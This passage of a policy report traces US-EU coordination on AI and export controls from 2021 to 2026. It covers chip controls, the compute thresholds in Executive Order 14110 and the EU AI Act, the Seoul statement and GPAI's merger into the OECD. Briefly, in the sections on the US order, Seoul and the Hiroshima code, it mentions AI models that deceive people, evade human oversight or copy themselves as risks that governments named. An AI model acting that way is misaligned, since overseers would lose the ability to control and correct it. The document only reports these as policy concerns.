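The Council did not adopt or propose a compute threshold at any of these meetings. None appears in the Pittsburgh statement, the Paris-Saclay conclusions on AI, the draft roadmap, or the results on AI that ministers announced at Luleå and Leuven. The draft statement of November 2022 treats computing power as a resource. In a bracketed passage, negotiators considered pooling AI models and computing power for research on subjects such as extreme weather and the electricity grid.

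The absence is easy to explain for the first four meetings, because neither the US nor the EU had yet adopted a compute threshold for AI models. That changed before the last two ministerial meetings, with the US executive order in October 2023 and the EU negotiators' agreement on the AI Act that December.

### Was vocabulary the right place to start?

Supporters of the roadmap saw the modest start as a strength. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, stressed in *The U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council's Joint AI Roadmap Provides Practical Steps* that the two sides were trying to make their separate rules work together rather than harmonise them, and that they needed to understand each other's terms to do so. The Congressional Research Service likewise found that where the partners disagreed on regulation, they used the Council to look for "mutually reinforcing" approaches.

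Officials who want to accept each other's tests first have to agree on what their terms mean. If one laboratory measures robustness by adding random noise to images and another by having experts attack the system, their scores cannot be compared, even if both reports use the word "robustness". Omaar nevertheless thought the real test of the roadmap would be cooperation on standards, where Europe had shut out experts from foreign firms that had long contributed to its standards work.

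Others had doubts about the Council as a whole. Internationale Politik Quarterly's *EU-US Trade and Technology Council Reaches Crossroads* noted that officials deliberately kept old disputes, such as those over agriculture and public procurement, off the agenda in favor of new fields, including trustworthy AI, where both sides were still writing their rules and might move in the same direction. Valdis Dombrovskis, one of the Commission's two co-chairs, said before the December 2022 meeting that the Council had to prove it could deliver "concrete and tangible results" (Agence Europe's *EU expects tangible results after third EU-US Trade and Technology Council meeting*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Welcomes TTC Progress and Urges Greater Ambition* (2022) praised the progress on AI but expressed growing concern about what the Council could achieve.

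Governments did not need the shared vocabulary before aligning compute thresholds, because they can use the same number without agreeing on what makes AI trustworthy. They do need a common way to count operations, but the roadmap's list of terms to define did not cover that subject. The list came from an earlier debate about bias, safety and the uses of AI.

The criticism that the Council avoided a decision on thresholds is unfair for the period before late 2023. There was no such decision to make until then, and the Commission could not have promised the Americans a figure while it was still negotiating the AI Act with the European Parliament and the member states. The criticism is much stronger for the months before the Leuven meeting. By then the two sides had published thresholds that differed by a factor of ten, and they had three expert groups that met regularly. They could have asked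 those experts for a common method of counting training compute without changing either law.

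## 2021 to 2024: the Council's work on export controls and end-use monitoring

### The Pittsburgh principles

One of the Council's working groups compared AI terms, and another dealt with export controls. Ministers set out eight principles for the export control group in an annex to the Pittsburgh statement of September 2021, which USTR published. They agreed that controls on dual-use items work best when many countries apply them and should not unduly disrupt supply chains. They wanted to restrict surveillance technology that could help governments violate human rights. They also shared concerns about the "civil-military fusion policies of certain actors", a phrase that usually refers to China's efforts to use civilian technology for its armed forces.

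In one principle, which became important a year later, the two sides recognised the value of consulting each other before either introduced controls outside multilateral regimes such as the Wassenaar Arrangement. They added the words "where appropriate and feasible", so each kept the right to act alone.

Ministers asked the working group to exchange information on risky destinations and buyers, consult on planned rules, compare licensing and enforcement, and help other countries build up their own controls. They also asked it to hold joint events for exporters, starting on 27 October 2021. The annex mentions emerging technologies in general, but not AI.

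Three export control specialists, Wolf, Kilcrease and Helder (2022), told the two governments that the annex reflected a significant change in the role and purpose of dual-use controls. Governments had traditionally used these controls to keep particular items out of weapons programmes. The annex also covered human rights abuses and other countries' strategies for acquiring technology.

### The turn to Russia

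The working group first met on 26 January 2022. Its initial programme covered licensing practices, sensitive and emerging technologies, and help for countries in the Western Balkans. Four weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine. A senior Commission official said in a briefing quoted in EUbulletin's *Tightening Screws on Autocrats* that "it was easy for us to change track" because American and European officials already knew each other from the working groups.

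By the Paris-Saclay meeting in May 2022, the United States and the EU had banned three groups of exports to Russia and Belarus, with limited exceptions. The ministers' statement from the meeting, published by the US Department of Commerce, describes these as items on the multilateral control lists, other advanced technology with potential military uses, and items for military users or their suppliers. The second group included electronics, lasers, sensors and aircraft equipment that no multilateral regime controlled. The two sides were therefore able to coordinate list-based controls outside the regimes when they agreed on the target.

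Officials discussed the technical details of these bans "on the margins" of the working group's work, but each side adopted them under its own law rather than through the group. The EU used a sanctions regulation instead of its dual-use regulation. EU sanctions single out a country and require the agreement of all member states, while the dual-use regulation governs exports to the whole world. At a meeting of national export control officials that May, someone suggested changing the title of the group's work programme to make the distinction clear, according to the Council of the EU's *Outcome of proceedings of the Working Party on Dual Use Goods* (2022). The ministers' statement in December made the distinction in a heading, "Export Controls and Sanction-Related Export Restrictions".

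### Sharing licence decisions

If one government refuses a licence, the buyer may try a supplier in another country. Governments can make this harder by telling each other whom they have refused and why.

The EU's national authorities already share such information through an internal electronic system. In May 2022 the Commission proposed adding a function to exchange data with partner countries about the restrictions on Russia and Belarus. Most member states supported an exchange, but some doubted that it belonged in a system containing sensitive internal information. They wanted time to consider its legal basis, its security and what they would get in return. The United States had already shared some of its data.

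Progress on sharing licensing information was slow. In December 2022 ministers promised regular exchanges that would include approvals and refusals. According to Council of the EU minutes, the Commission told member states the following month that it was ready to exchange data and was waiting for the Americans, and reported in October 2023 that no new exchange with partner countries had taken place. At Leuven in April 2024, ministers welcomed a platform for exchanging licensing information on Russia, in a statement published by USTR. They also said that regular exchanges had helped the two sides apply their restrictions consistently, but did not say how many decisions had been shared.

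### Diversion through third countries

Export bans also fail when traders elsewhere buy the goods and pass them on. At Luleå in May 2023, ministers said, in a passage reproduced by the trade newsletter WTTL, that they had identified the categories of goods most critical to Russia on the battlefield and designed restrictions on technology found in Iranian-made drones. By the Leuven meeting, the two sides and their partners had a common list of high-priority items, which customs officers and companies could use to look for suspicious orders.

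The two sides also encouraged other governments to strengthen their controls, for instance by providing secure software for processing licences. The EU's assistance programme began with four countries in 2004 and covered more than 30 by 2022, at least 17 of which had adopted some version of the EU's control list. But the Commission told member states in May 2022 that coordination with the Americans mostly meant exchanging information rather than running common programmes.

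It is hard to say how much diversion this prevented. The EU's special envoy for sanctions visited or contacted several countries, including Turkey and Kazakhstan, that goods might pass through to reach Russia. In October 2023 the Commission still described circumvention through China and India as a big challenge.

### Simpler trade between the two sides

Exporters hoped the working group would also reduce paperwork. US controls can still apply to an item after it leaves the country. If a French company builds a controlled American sensor into an instrument and sells the instrument to India, it may need both a French and an American licence. EU law generally does not apply to European goods in this way after they leave the EU.

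In their December 2022 statement, published by the White House, the two sides announced a pilot exchange of information on where US exports to Europe and European exports to the US end up. At the Luleå meeting, they were still working to clarify and simplify re-export procedures. At Leuven, they cited wider US licence exceptions for EU member states but were still "mapping out measures" that might help.

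They had more success in coordinating changes to their control lists. In 2022 the Australia Group, a regime for chemical and biological items, agreed on new controls that included marine toxins. The EU normally updates its list once a year, but it made an exceptional update that took effect in May 2023 to avoid lagging far behind the United States. In March 2023 the Commission counted only two completed actions in the group's work plan, apart from two events for exporters. These were this update and a general alignment of EU and US rules, according to the Council of the EU's *Outcome of proceedings of the Working Party on Dual Use Goods* (2023).

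### Two systems of end-use monitoring

The US Bureau of Industry and Security has officers at several American embassies and consulates who check buyers in person. Before the bureau grants a licence, an officer may visit the buyer to see whether it is a real business with a plausible need for the item. After delivery, an officer may ask to see the item and find out how the buyer uses it.

If the bureau cannot verify a buyer, it can place the company on its Unverified List, which bars exporters from using licence exceptions for sales to it. The Entity List is stricter, because exporters need a licence to sell listed companies some or all of the items under US jurisdiction, and officials often refuse. Some governments, including China's, had delayed or prevented American end-use checks. From 7 October 2022, the bureau could add a company to the Entity List if the company's host government persistently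 failed to cooperate with these checks, according to the law firm Steptoe's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China* (2022).

In the EU, national authorities apply the dual-use law, Regulation 2021/821. They typically examine export licence applications and ask for a signed statement of the intended end use. The regulation does not create an EU inspection service that visits buyers abroad.

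| Question | United States | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on licences? | The Bureau of Industry and Security, in consultation with other departments | The authorities of 27 member states |
| Who checks buyers abroad? | US officers, before or after delivery | No common service; national practice varies |
| What if a check is impossible? | The buyer may go on the Unverified List and then the Entity List | The dual-use regulation has no common list of unverified buyers |
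| Do controls follow re-exports? | Often | Generally not |

Member states differ even in routine matters. In January 2023 they compared how they grant global licences, which allow a trusted company to make many exports. Most required the company to submit its internal compliance programme (its procedures for following export rules) with the application. Five states examined the programme only later, during an audit or a visit. The authorities also collected different data, and some could not say how much companies had exported under general and global licences, or to which countries.

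These differences limit what a joint system could do. Suppose a US officer finds that a trader in Dubai has passed controlled chips to a banned buyer. The US can add the trader to the Entity List, which restricts anyone from selling it the affected American items. If the trader tries to buy an equivalent item from a European supplier, a national authority in the EU can block the sale only if it learns of the case, accepts the evidence and finds grounds in its own law to refuse. The dual-use regulation requires an authority to consult any member state that has refused an essentially identical export, but this duty does not cover American refusals.

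The two sides mostly exchanged names, which they could do without changing their laws. Joint checks would have required shared inspection standards and an agreement to act on each other's findings, and the Council's statements up to 2024 contain neither.

### The American chip controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022, the United States restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the means of making them. The main instruments, according to the accounting firm EY (2022), were new licence requirements for items on the control list, wider US jurisdiction over foreign products made with American technology, and end-use rules for supercomputers and chip factories.

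For a chip to fall under the new list entry, it had to meet two conditions. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and it had to reach a processing score of at least 4,800. To calculate the score, an exporter multiplied the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on. For Nvidia's A100 at 16 bits:

312 × 16 = 4,992

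The A100 also transferred data at 600 gigabytes per second, so it met both conditions. These conditions applied to hardware speed, not training compute, so a developer could still train a large model on many slower chips, although at greater cost. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which was as fast as the A100 but had slower connections to other chips. The United States tightened the rules on 17 October 2023, according to Global Trade Alert, a database of trade measures. The new version no longer depended on connection speed.

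Jan-Peter Kleinhans of the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung explained the controls to the EU's national export control officials in March 2023. In his view, the Americans' main concern was that militaries would plan and simulate future wars with machine learning, which would give an advantage to the country with the best computing infrastructure. He thought they were less concerned with chips for tanks or missiles. But he considered the restrictions on memory chips an industrial policy measure to keep a subsidised Chinese manufacturer out of the market.

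European governments had much more reason to join the controls and give up sales to China if they accepted the military argument than if they saw the controls mainly as protection for American companies.

### How much the Americans consulted

The EU's member states apparently received a detailed explanation only after the US decision. *Attendance of the US Deputy Assistant Secretary of Commerce* (2022), a Council of the EU note dated 7 October, proposed that an American official explain "recently introduced unilateral controls" to them by video on 12 October. The note does not name the controls. It probably means the chip rules, though Washington had also written to Nvidia and AMD in August to restrict sales of their most advanced AI chips to China. The Commission may have heard more in private.

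At the Council's next meeting, in December 2022, ministers said they continued to consult on new regulatory actions, but did not mention the chip rules in their conclusions on export controls. By March 2023 the working group was exchanging information on US risk assessments, the technical parameters of unilateral US rules and their effects on supply chains. At Luleå the two sides promised to "further consult each other in advance" of controls on sensitive items. The two sides had thus come to use the working group to discuss US decisions, but they did not make those decisions together.

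### Direct talks with the Netherlands and Japan

To slow China's chip production, the United States needed cooperation from the countries that make the most advanced manufacturing equipment. The Dutch company ASML dominates lithography, the process that prints circuits onto silicon, and Japanese companies are strong in several other steps. The US government negotiated directly with the Dutch and Japanese governments. The Netherlands announced restrictions on advanced chipmaking equipment on 30 June 2023 and expanded them on 6 September 2024. Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment took effect in July 2023.

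There were practical reasons to bypass the Trade and Technology Council. Japan was not a member, and the Commission could not issue or refuse a Dutch licence. In June 2023 member states reminded the Commission that exports were their exclusive domain, according to the Council of the EU's minutes. The Dutch government used Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation, which lets a member state control items outside the common EU list on public security grounds. Under Article 10, other member states can require a licence for items on such a national list. In March 2023, however, almost half the member states had no national list.

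The Commission wanted a larger role, and told member states that month that it saw a need for EU-level controls on advanced technology where no global policy existed. There was also disagreement about how openly to confront China. Before the Luleå meeting, the Commission persuaded Washington to remove certain references from the joint statement, as Agence Europe reported in *EU27 get agreement on softening language on China in joint statement*.

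### The consensus problem in the Wassenaar Arrangement

The usual way to coordinate chip controls would have been the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 participating states include the United States, Japan, Russia and almost all EU members. Every participant must consent to a new list entry, so Russia can block one meant to restrict technology exports to itself or to China, which is not a participant.

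After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, officials cancelled a meeting of the Wassenaar Arrangement's experts. Ireland, which chaired the Arrangement's plenary in 2022, reported a general understanding that replacing the Arrangement was not an option. In May 2023 Sweden led EU members and their partners in two walkouts, and participants postponed some issues until October. The EU's common control list normally follows the export control regimes, so a deadlock in Wassenaar also slows changes to EU law.

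The regime could still agree on technical changes. In December 2022 participants agreed to change controls on lasers, marine systems and gas turbine engines, among other items, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Dual-Use Export Controls Updated*. In October 2023 the Spanish presidency of the Council of the EU described the experts' latest discussions as cooperative. But an American proposal to deny China advanced AI chips had little chance of passing.

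Wassenaar's rules only partly explain why the Council produced no joint chip controls. The United States and the EU had already coordinated informally to restrict Russian access to technology that no regime controlled, and they could have done the same for chips. But the member states had not agreed to restrict China in the same way, and national governments kept control of the licences.

### Why AI models were not on the agenda

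Neither side had a specific export control on model weights until the United States introduced one in January 2025, so the working group had no such rules to align before then. According to the Council of the EU's minutes, the draft agenda for the group's May 2023 meeting named quantum and surveillance technologies as examples of sensitive technology, but not AI models.

EU officials had only begun to consider controls on AI exports. In October 2023 the Spanish presidency told member states that the draft AI Act lacked effective control of military AI, which it considered necessary for controlling AI exports. It also pointed out that most AI technology consists of software and other intangible goods, which customs officers cannot inspect at a border. Member states supported asking an expert group to assess the risks of AI, but creating a control-list entry with a compute threshold would still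 have taken several more steps.

Cloud computing posed a further difficulty because a foreign customer can train a model on chips in a European data centre without importing any hardware. In June 2023 Giovanna Maletta of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute told member states that it was unclear how EU controls applied to cloud services. Most member states had issued no specific guidance, and only two had guidelines devoted to the subject.

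### Assessments of the working group

At Paris-Saclay, American and European ministers gave the group much of the credit for their response to Russia, calling the foundation they had laid through the Council "indispensable" for their cooperation on export controls and sanctions. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Main EU and US export controls on trade with Russia* (2022) also concluded that the group had let the two sides coordinate quickly, because its experts already worked together.

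That is plausible, but the group had met only once before the invasion. Officials already had contacts through an EU–US dialogue on export controls, and governments coordinated sanctions through the G7. The group probably saved time on technical details, but national leaders decided to punish Russia.

Outside analysts examined the consequences for China policy more closely. A few days after the Paris-Saclay meeting, *Searching for economic security in an age of confrontation* (2022), from the think tank European Policy Centre, described Russia as the immediate threat and China as the "implicit adversary". Kleinhans expected the Americans to keep expanding their controls and warned that the EU lacked the resources and knowledge to judge the effects. He recommended a permanent research unit in each national administration, or at EU level, to study technology supply chains. Without one, European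 officials would depend on others' analysis when deciding whether to support a new control.

At Leuven in April 2024, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo asked the Europeans to help stop the diversion of advanced chips to China. Export Compliance Daily's *TTC Highlights Progress on Export Licensing, US Stresses Enforcement* quoted her saying that each time the United States found a diversion, "we need our allies to work with us to crack down". The meeting's joint statement did not specifically mention export restrictions on China.

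## 2023 and 2024: Washington and Brussels choose different compute thresholds

### The American order of October 2023

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, five months after the Council's meeting in Luleå. The order covered subjects from jobs to privacy, and its compute thresholds are in section 4.2 (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110*, 2023).

That section gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to require reports from companies developing or planning to develop "dual-use foundation models". The order defines these mainly by what they can do, as widely applicable models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. One example is a model that makes it much easier for non-experts to produce a biological weapon.

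A company can hardly know before training whether a model will fit that description, so the order set provisional technical conditions to apply until the Commerce Department wrote its own.

| What a company had to report | Provisional threshold |
|---|---|
| A model | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes | More than 10^23 operations in training |
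| A computing cluster | A theoretical top speed of 10^20 operations per second, in one data centre, with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second |

The biological threshold is a thousand times lower than the general one. The order does not explain the difference, but models of DNA and proteins are usually much smaller than general language models, and few if any would have come near 10^26.

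The cluster threshold is based on hardware speed, and reaching it would take about 320,000 A100 chips. Running at top speed, such a cluster would complete 10^26 operations in about twelve days. Officials would therefore learn who could train a very large model, even if nobody had started.

Companies above the model thresholds had to describe their training plans, say who held the model weights and explain how the weights were protected from theft. They also had to share the results of any safety tests, including tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons, find software vulnerabilities or copy itself. Section 4.2 only required companies to report what they had done, although Heim and Koessler write at one point that the order required them to carry out such tests and secure the weights. No company needed permission to train or release a model.

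Another provision directed the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer that trained a model above 10^26 operations on a cluster of the size in the table. A French start-up that rented American servers for such a run would have been reported to the US government even if it had no customers in the United States.

### The legal basis and the revocation

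An executive order cannot create new legal powers, so Biden relied on existing ones. He based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which allows the president to collect information on whether American industry can support national defence. He based the cloud provision on a law about economic emergencies.

The Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to AI companies on 26 January 2024. In September it proposed a permanent system of quarterly notifications in the Federal Register (2024). A company would have to announce any training run above 10^26 operations planned for the next six months, then answer the bureau's questions within 30 days. The bureau moved biological models to a separate survey. For clusters, it raised the connection-speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that all the machines be in one data centre. It also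 counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, as the usual formula for training compute does.

The bureau argued that arms manufacturers would need advanced AI models to stay competitive, so the government had to know who was building them and how reliable they were. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, disagreed, calling important parts of the order a "significant overreach" of the president's authority under the Act. The Act does explicitly allow the government to gather information for studies of industry, which makes a reporting duty easier to justify legally than a licence requirement would have been. The bureau's questions about misuse by terrorists and foreign adversaries are harder to connect to industrial capacity.

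The system was still only a proposal when Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The reporting duty had lasted less than fifteen months. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists the order among dozens of Biden's measures and does not specifically criticize the compute threshold. The outgoing administration had just used 10^26 again in an export control rule.

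### Systemic risk in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act has a class for the most powerful models, called "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under Article 51(1), a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have high impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (European Commission, *Article 51*).

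The legal test is therefore capability, and training compute serves as evidence of it. The Act's preamble, on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, describes high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That standard rises as the best models improve, but the compute threshold changes only when someone revises it.

Under Article 52 (European Commission, *Article 52*), a provider, usually the model's developer, must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Developers reserve chips long before a large training run, so they will often know that a model will cross the threshold before it does.

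With its notification, the provider may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. It might show that an inefficient training method wasted most of the compute and produced a mediocre model. The provider has to make the case, and if the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model stays classified as posing systemic risk.

The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists seven criteria:

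- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, which officials may estimate from cost, time or energy use
- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- test results, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market
- the number of registered end users

Only the criterion on market reach has a numerical threshold. The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission must still weigh the other criteria before classifying the model as one with systemic risk. It could classify DeepSeek-V3, trained with about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, in this way. The developer could ask for a reassessment after six months, but would have to give new reasons.

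Providers of all general-purpose AI models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, providers of models with systemic risk must also test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware from attack. The classification matters particularly for developers of open-source models, who are normally exempt from some of the documentation duties. They lose the exemption if their model poses systemic risk, because they cannot easily add safeguards once anyone can download the weights.

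### Who can change the figures

Article 51 requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of the EU objects. It could also add thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the Act contains no formula for adjusting the threshold automatically and cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise it to 10^26.

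The Commission has not changed the threshold. EU lawmakers amended the AI Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which simplifies several of its rules, but the consolidated text of Article 51 from later that month still sets the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations.

The executive order gave the US Commerce Secretary a similar power, to be used after consulting the secretaries of state, defence and energy and the director of national intelligence. Between August 2024, when the AI Act entered into force, and January 2025, either side could have matched the other's figure without new legislation. However, the Commission would have had to justify a change by technological progress, not by a wish to agree with Washington.

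### Where the two numbers came from

Neither law includes a calculation that leads to its threshold. The main evidence is what officials said the figures were for.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in September 2024 that 10^26 operations exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". It estimated that between zero and fifteen companies were above the thresholds for models and clusters. In July 2023, leading AI companies had made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration, several of which applied only to models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 and all others then available. A threshold just above existing models fits that approach, although the order does not make the connection.

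The EU figure appeared late in the legislative process. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no compute threshold, and neither did the European Parliament's June 2023 position. Negotiators agreed on 10^25, a lower threshold than the American one, in the final talks that December, about five weeks after Biden had signed his order.

In 2023 the Commission said that the capabilities of models above 10^25 FLOP were "not yet well enough understood" (quoted in Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, 2024). It later said the threshold was meant to capture models at least as capable as the most advanced so far. It put the cost of training such a model at tens of millions of euros. That is well above Heim and Koessler's figure of $7 million for renting the chips, and presumably includes other expenses.

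The EU wanted its threshold to cover the best models of the day, while the US set its threshold above nearly all of them. The difference makes sense given what each law required. The US government wanted early warning of the next generation of models, and a reporting duty can be useful before any company is subject to it. The EU wanted companies to reduce the risks of models that Europeans were about to use, and with a threshold of 10^26 its strictest rules would at first have applied to almost no companies.

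The tenfold gap between the thresholds was also smaller than it sounds. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute had been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, it grows tenfold in about twenty months, so the two thresholds were roughly one generation of models apart.

On the published evidence, Washington and Brussels each chose their own threshold. Neither Biden's order nor the EU's AI Act mentions the OECD, GPAI or the Council playing any part in the choice, and neither the OECD nor the Council had published a compute threshold to copy. Biden's order calls for work with allies on a framework for managing AI risks, but the officials it required the Commerce Secretary to consult on the technical conditions were all American. Recital 111 of the AI Act lists scientists, industry and civil society, but not foreign governments, as the AI Office's partners in revising the threshold.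 American and European officials may still have compared figures in private.

### One model under both laws

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, a little over a week before the AI Act entered into force. The model was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold of 10^25 but below the US threshold of 10^26.

| Question | US executive order | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the model? | At 38% of the threshold | At 3.8 times the threshold |
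| What must Meta do? | Nothing for this model | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model |
| Can Meta contest this? | No need | Yes, by showing that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk |
| Can officials cover a model below the threshold? | Only by changing the technical conditions for all models | Yes, by designating it individually |
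| Did the duties apply in 2024? | Yes, for models above the threshold | No, they began on 2 August 2025 |

The cluster threshold would not have changed the American result. Meta used up to 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a top speed of about 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits:

16,000 × (989 × 10^12) ≈ 1.6 × 10^19 operations per second

That is about a sixth of the cluster threshold. Meta would not have had to report Llama 3.1 405B, but it would have had to report a cluster above the threshold or plans for a successor model above 10^26 operations.

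In 2024 Meta had no duties for this model in the United States or the EU (last row of the table), because the American order did not cover it and the AI Act's duties did not yet apply. The AI Act also gives providers until August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance. Trump had revoked the American order by the time the EU's duties took effect, so the two governments never enforced their different thresholds at the same time, although companies had to plan for both during 2024.

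In the month Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, the Canadian AI developer Cohere argued in its policy paper that existing models were unlikely to meet the current thresholds. That was reasonable for the American threshold, but Meta's model was well above the European one.

### The Seoul statement of May 2024

Governments tried once in this period to agree on thresholds internationally, outside all three forums. At the AI Seoul Summit on 22 May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU said in a statement that they aimed to identify thresholds at which the risks from the most capable AI models would be severe without adequate safeguards. The countries included the United States, Britain, Japan and India, but not China.

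The ministers did not propose a threshold in FLOP. Their examples of severe risks were models that could substantially help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying themselves. In this report's terms, these are capability and risk thresholds. The American order's definition of a dual-use foundation model includes very similar dangers, so the governments already agreed to some extent about what worried them. They still had to agree on how to test for these abilities and how much help with a weapon counts as substantial.

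They planned to develop proposals in time for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The declaration from that summit contained no thresholds for severe risks, and the United States and Britain did not sign it. The Trump administration had been in office for three weeks and was much more sceptical of international rules on AI than its predecessor.

Companies promised more than governments did. In Seoul, sixteen of them committed to setting thresholds at which a model's risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced, according to the text Cohere quotes. Several, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have published frameworks for doing this. But each company chooses its own thresholds and tests, so a model that triggers stricter safeguards at one company might not at another.

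## 2023 to 2026: the OECD takes over GPAI and the G7 reporting framework

In 2024 the OECD absorbed GPAI and was preparing a voluntary reporting framework for developers and users of advanced AI. Since February 2025 it has used the framework to publish AI companies' descriptions of their thresholds on behalf of the G7. This lets governments ask companies to describe their thresholds in the same place, even if every company sets its own.

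### The Franco-Canadian origins of GPAI

GPAI began as a Canadian proposal for an International Panel on AI, modelled on the UN's panel of climate scientists. France took up the idea, and every G7 member except the United States supported it at the 2019 Biarritz summit. According to *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), from the American think tank Brookings, the Trump administration joined in 2020 partly to shape the new body and build a coalition that would isolate China. The administration wanted no association with the climate panel, so the founders changed the name. It also wanted the OECD to host the secretariat.

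Outside experts did much of the work, in groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Publicly funded centres in Montreal and Paris organised the groups, and a third in Tokyo joined later.

In 2023 a group of GPAI experts, including the computer scientists Alistair Knott and Dino Pedreschi, proposed that developers should have to demonstrate a reliable way of detecting the content a foundation model generates before releasing it to the public. GPAI had no power to impose this requirement.

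### Why GPAI struggled

Brookings identifies three weaknesses in GPAI. The first was its structure. The centres in Montreal and Paris oversaw nearly all the substantive work, so other members felt that Canada and France were in control.

GPAI was also short of money. The founders had led prospective members to expect small, voluntary or in-kind contributions, and governments find it almost impossible to fund another government's research centre. Staff left often. Brookings estimates that a new international body of this kind needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years.

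The members and the experts also disagreed about GPAI's purpose. Many experts thought they would recommend policy. The United States and some large European countries insisted that governments would set norms elsewhere, for instance at the OECD, and that GPAI should build practical tools. The experts were frustrated and produced few useful results, while the OECD published its definition and classification of AI systems.

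GPAI grew from 15 members to 29 in four years, which Brookings considers its clearest success. But it was never likely to produce a common threshold for AI models, because some of its most powerful members did not want it to set norms.

### The merger of July 2024

The agreement under which the OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat was due to expire in December 2023, and negotiations on a new one failed. GPAI's members extended the agreement by six months and asked a working group to propose a solution. According to GPAI's concept note, the group proposed either keeping the existing structure with a secretariat outside the OECD or combining GPAI with the OECD's own work on AI. The members chose the second option in March 2024, and ministers announced the merger in New Delhi that July.

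The new partnership kept GPAI's name and started with 44 countries, six of them outside the OECD. All members are on an "equal footing", so Senegal has the same say as the United States over the work programme and the admission of new members. But the partnership follows the OECD's rules of procedure, and its budget is part of the OECD's. The annual fee for countries outside the OECD is well below the €54,000 that GPAI members previously contributed.

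The centres in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo kept seats on the steering group, but they need all members' approval to publish anything under GPAI's name. After members have had three weeks to comment, experts can pursue other projects under a related brand, without money from GPAI's budget.

Science|Business' *Two global AI initiatives merge* (2024) described the merged initiative as "just another programme at the OECD", though one in which non-members could influence policy. That description seems fair, because the OECD now provides the secretariat, the rules and most of the money.

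Any member can veto the admission of a new one, and OECD officials would not comment on whether China might join. Morocco decided to join after a ministers' meeting in Belgrade in late 2024, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. However, the OECD's membership list does not include Morocco.

### GPAI's work since the merger

The GPAI plenary met for the fifth time in June 2026. The OECD's AI website lists several key projects named by GPAI ministers, including better tracking of national AI policies, live data on investment and computing capacity, analysis of AI agents (systems that plan and act with some independence), and a larger catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. None of these projects classifies models.

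It is hard to say which of these results GPAI would have produced without the OECD, because the same secretariat serves both and approved publications carry both logos. The merger settled who pays the staff but made GPAI less distinct.

The ministers' list also includes making the G7's reporting framework easier to use and attracting more participants. This project is the most relevant to classifying models, because the framework is meant for organisations that work with the most advanced ones.

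### The Hiroshima code of conduct

The G7 countries started a joint process on generative AI at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023. They published a voluntary code of conduct on 30 October, the day President Biden signed his executive order on AI.

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (2023) lists eleven actions for developers. They should test their systems and reduce risks before release, watch for misuse afterwards, publish what the systems can and cannot do, and share information about incidents. They should have risk management policies and protect model weights from theft. They should help people recognise AI-generated content, fund safety research, work on problems such as climate change and disease, support technical standards, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

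Under the code, developers should consider risks including help with weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, discrimination and disinformation. Biden's order and the Seoul statement of 2024 cover several of the same dangers. The code is less strict about detection than the GPAI experts' proposal. Developers should "endeavor" to provide tools that identify their systems' output, but they may release a model without such a tool.

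The code applies to "the most advanced AI systems", including the most advanced foundation models and generative systems. The G7 did not set a threshold for "most advanced", either in FLOP or in test performance. It also let each jurisdiction implement the code's actions in its own way. The United States and the EU could therefore both support the code and still choose different compute thresholds.

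### The first questionnaire

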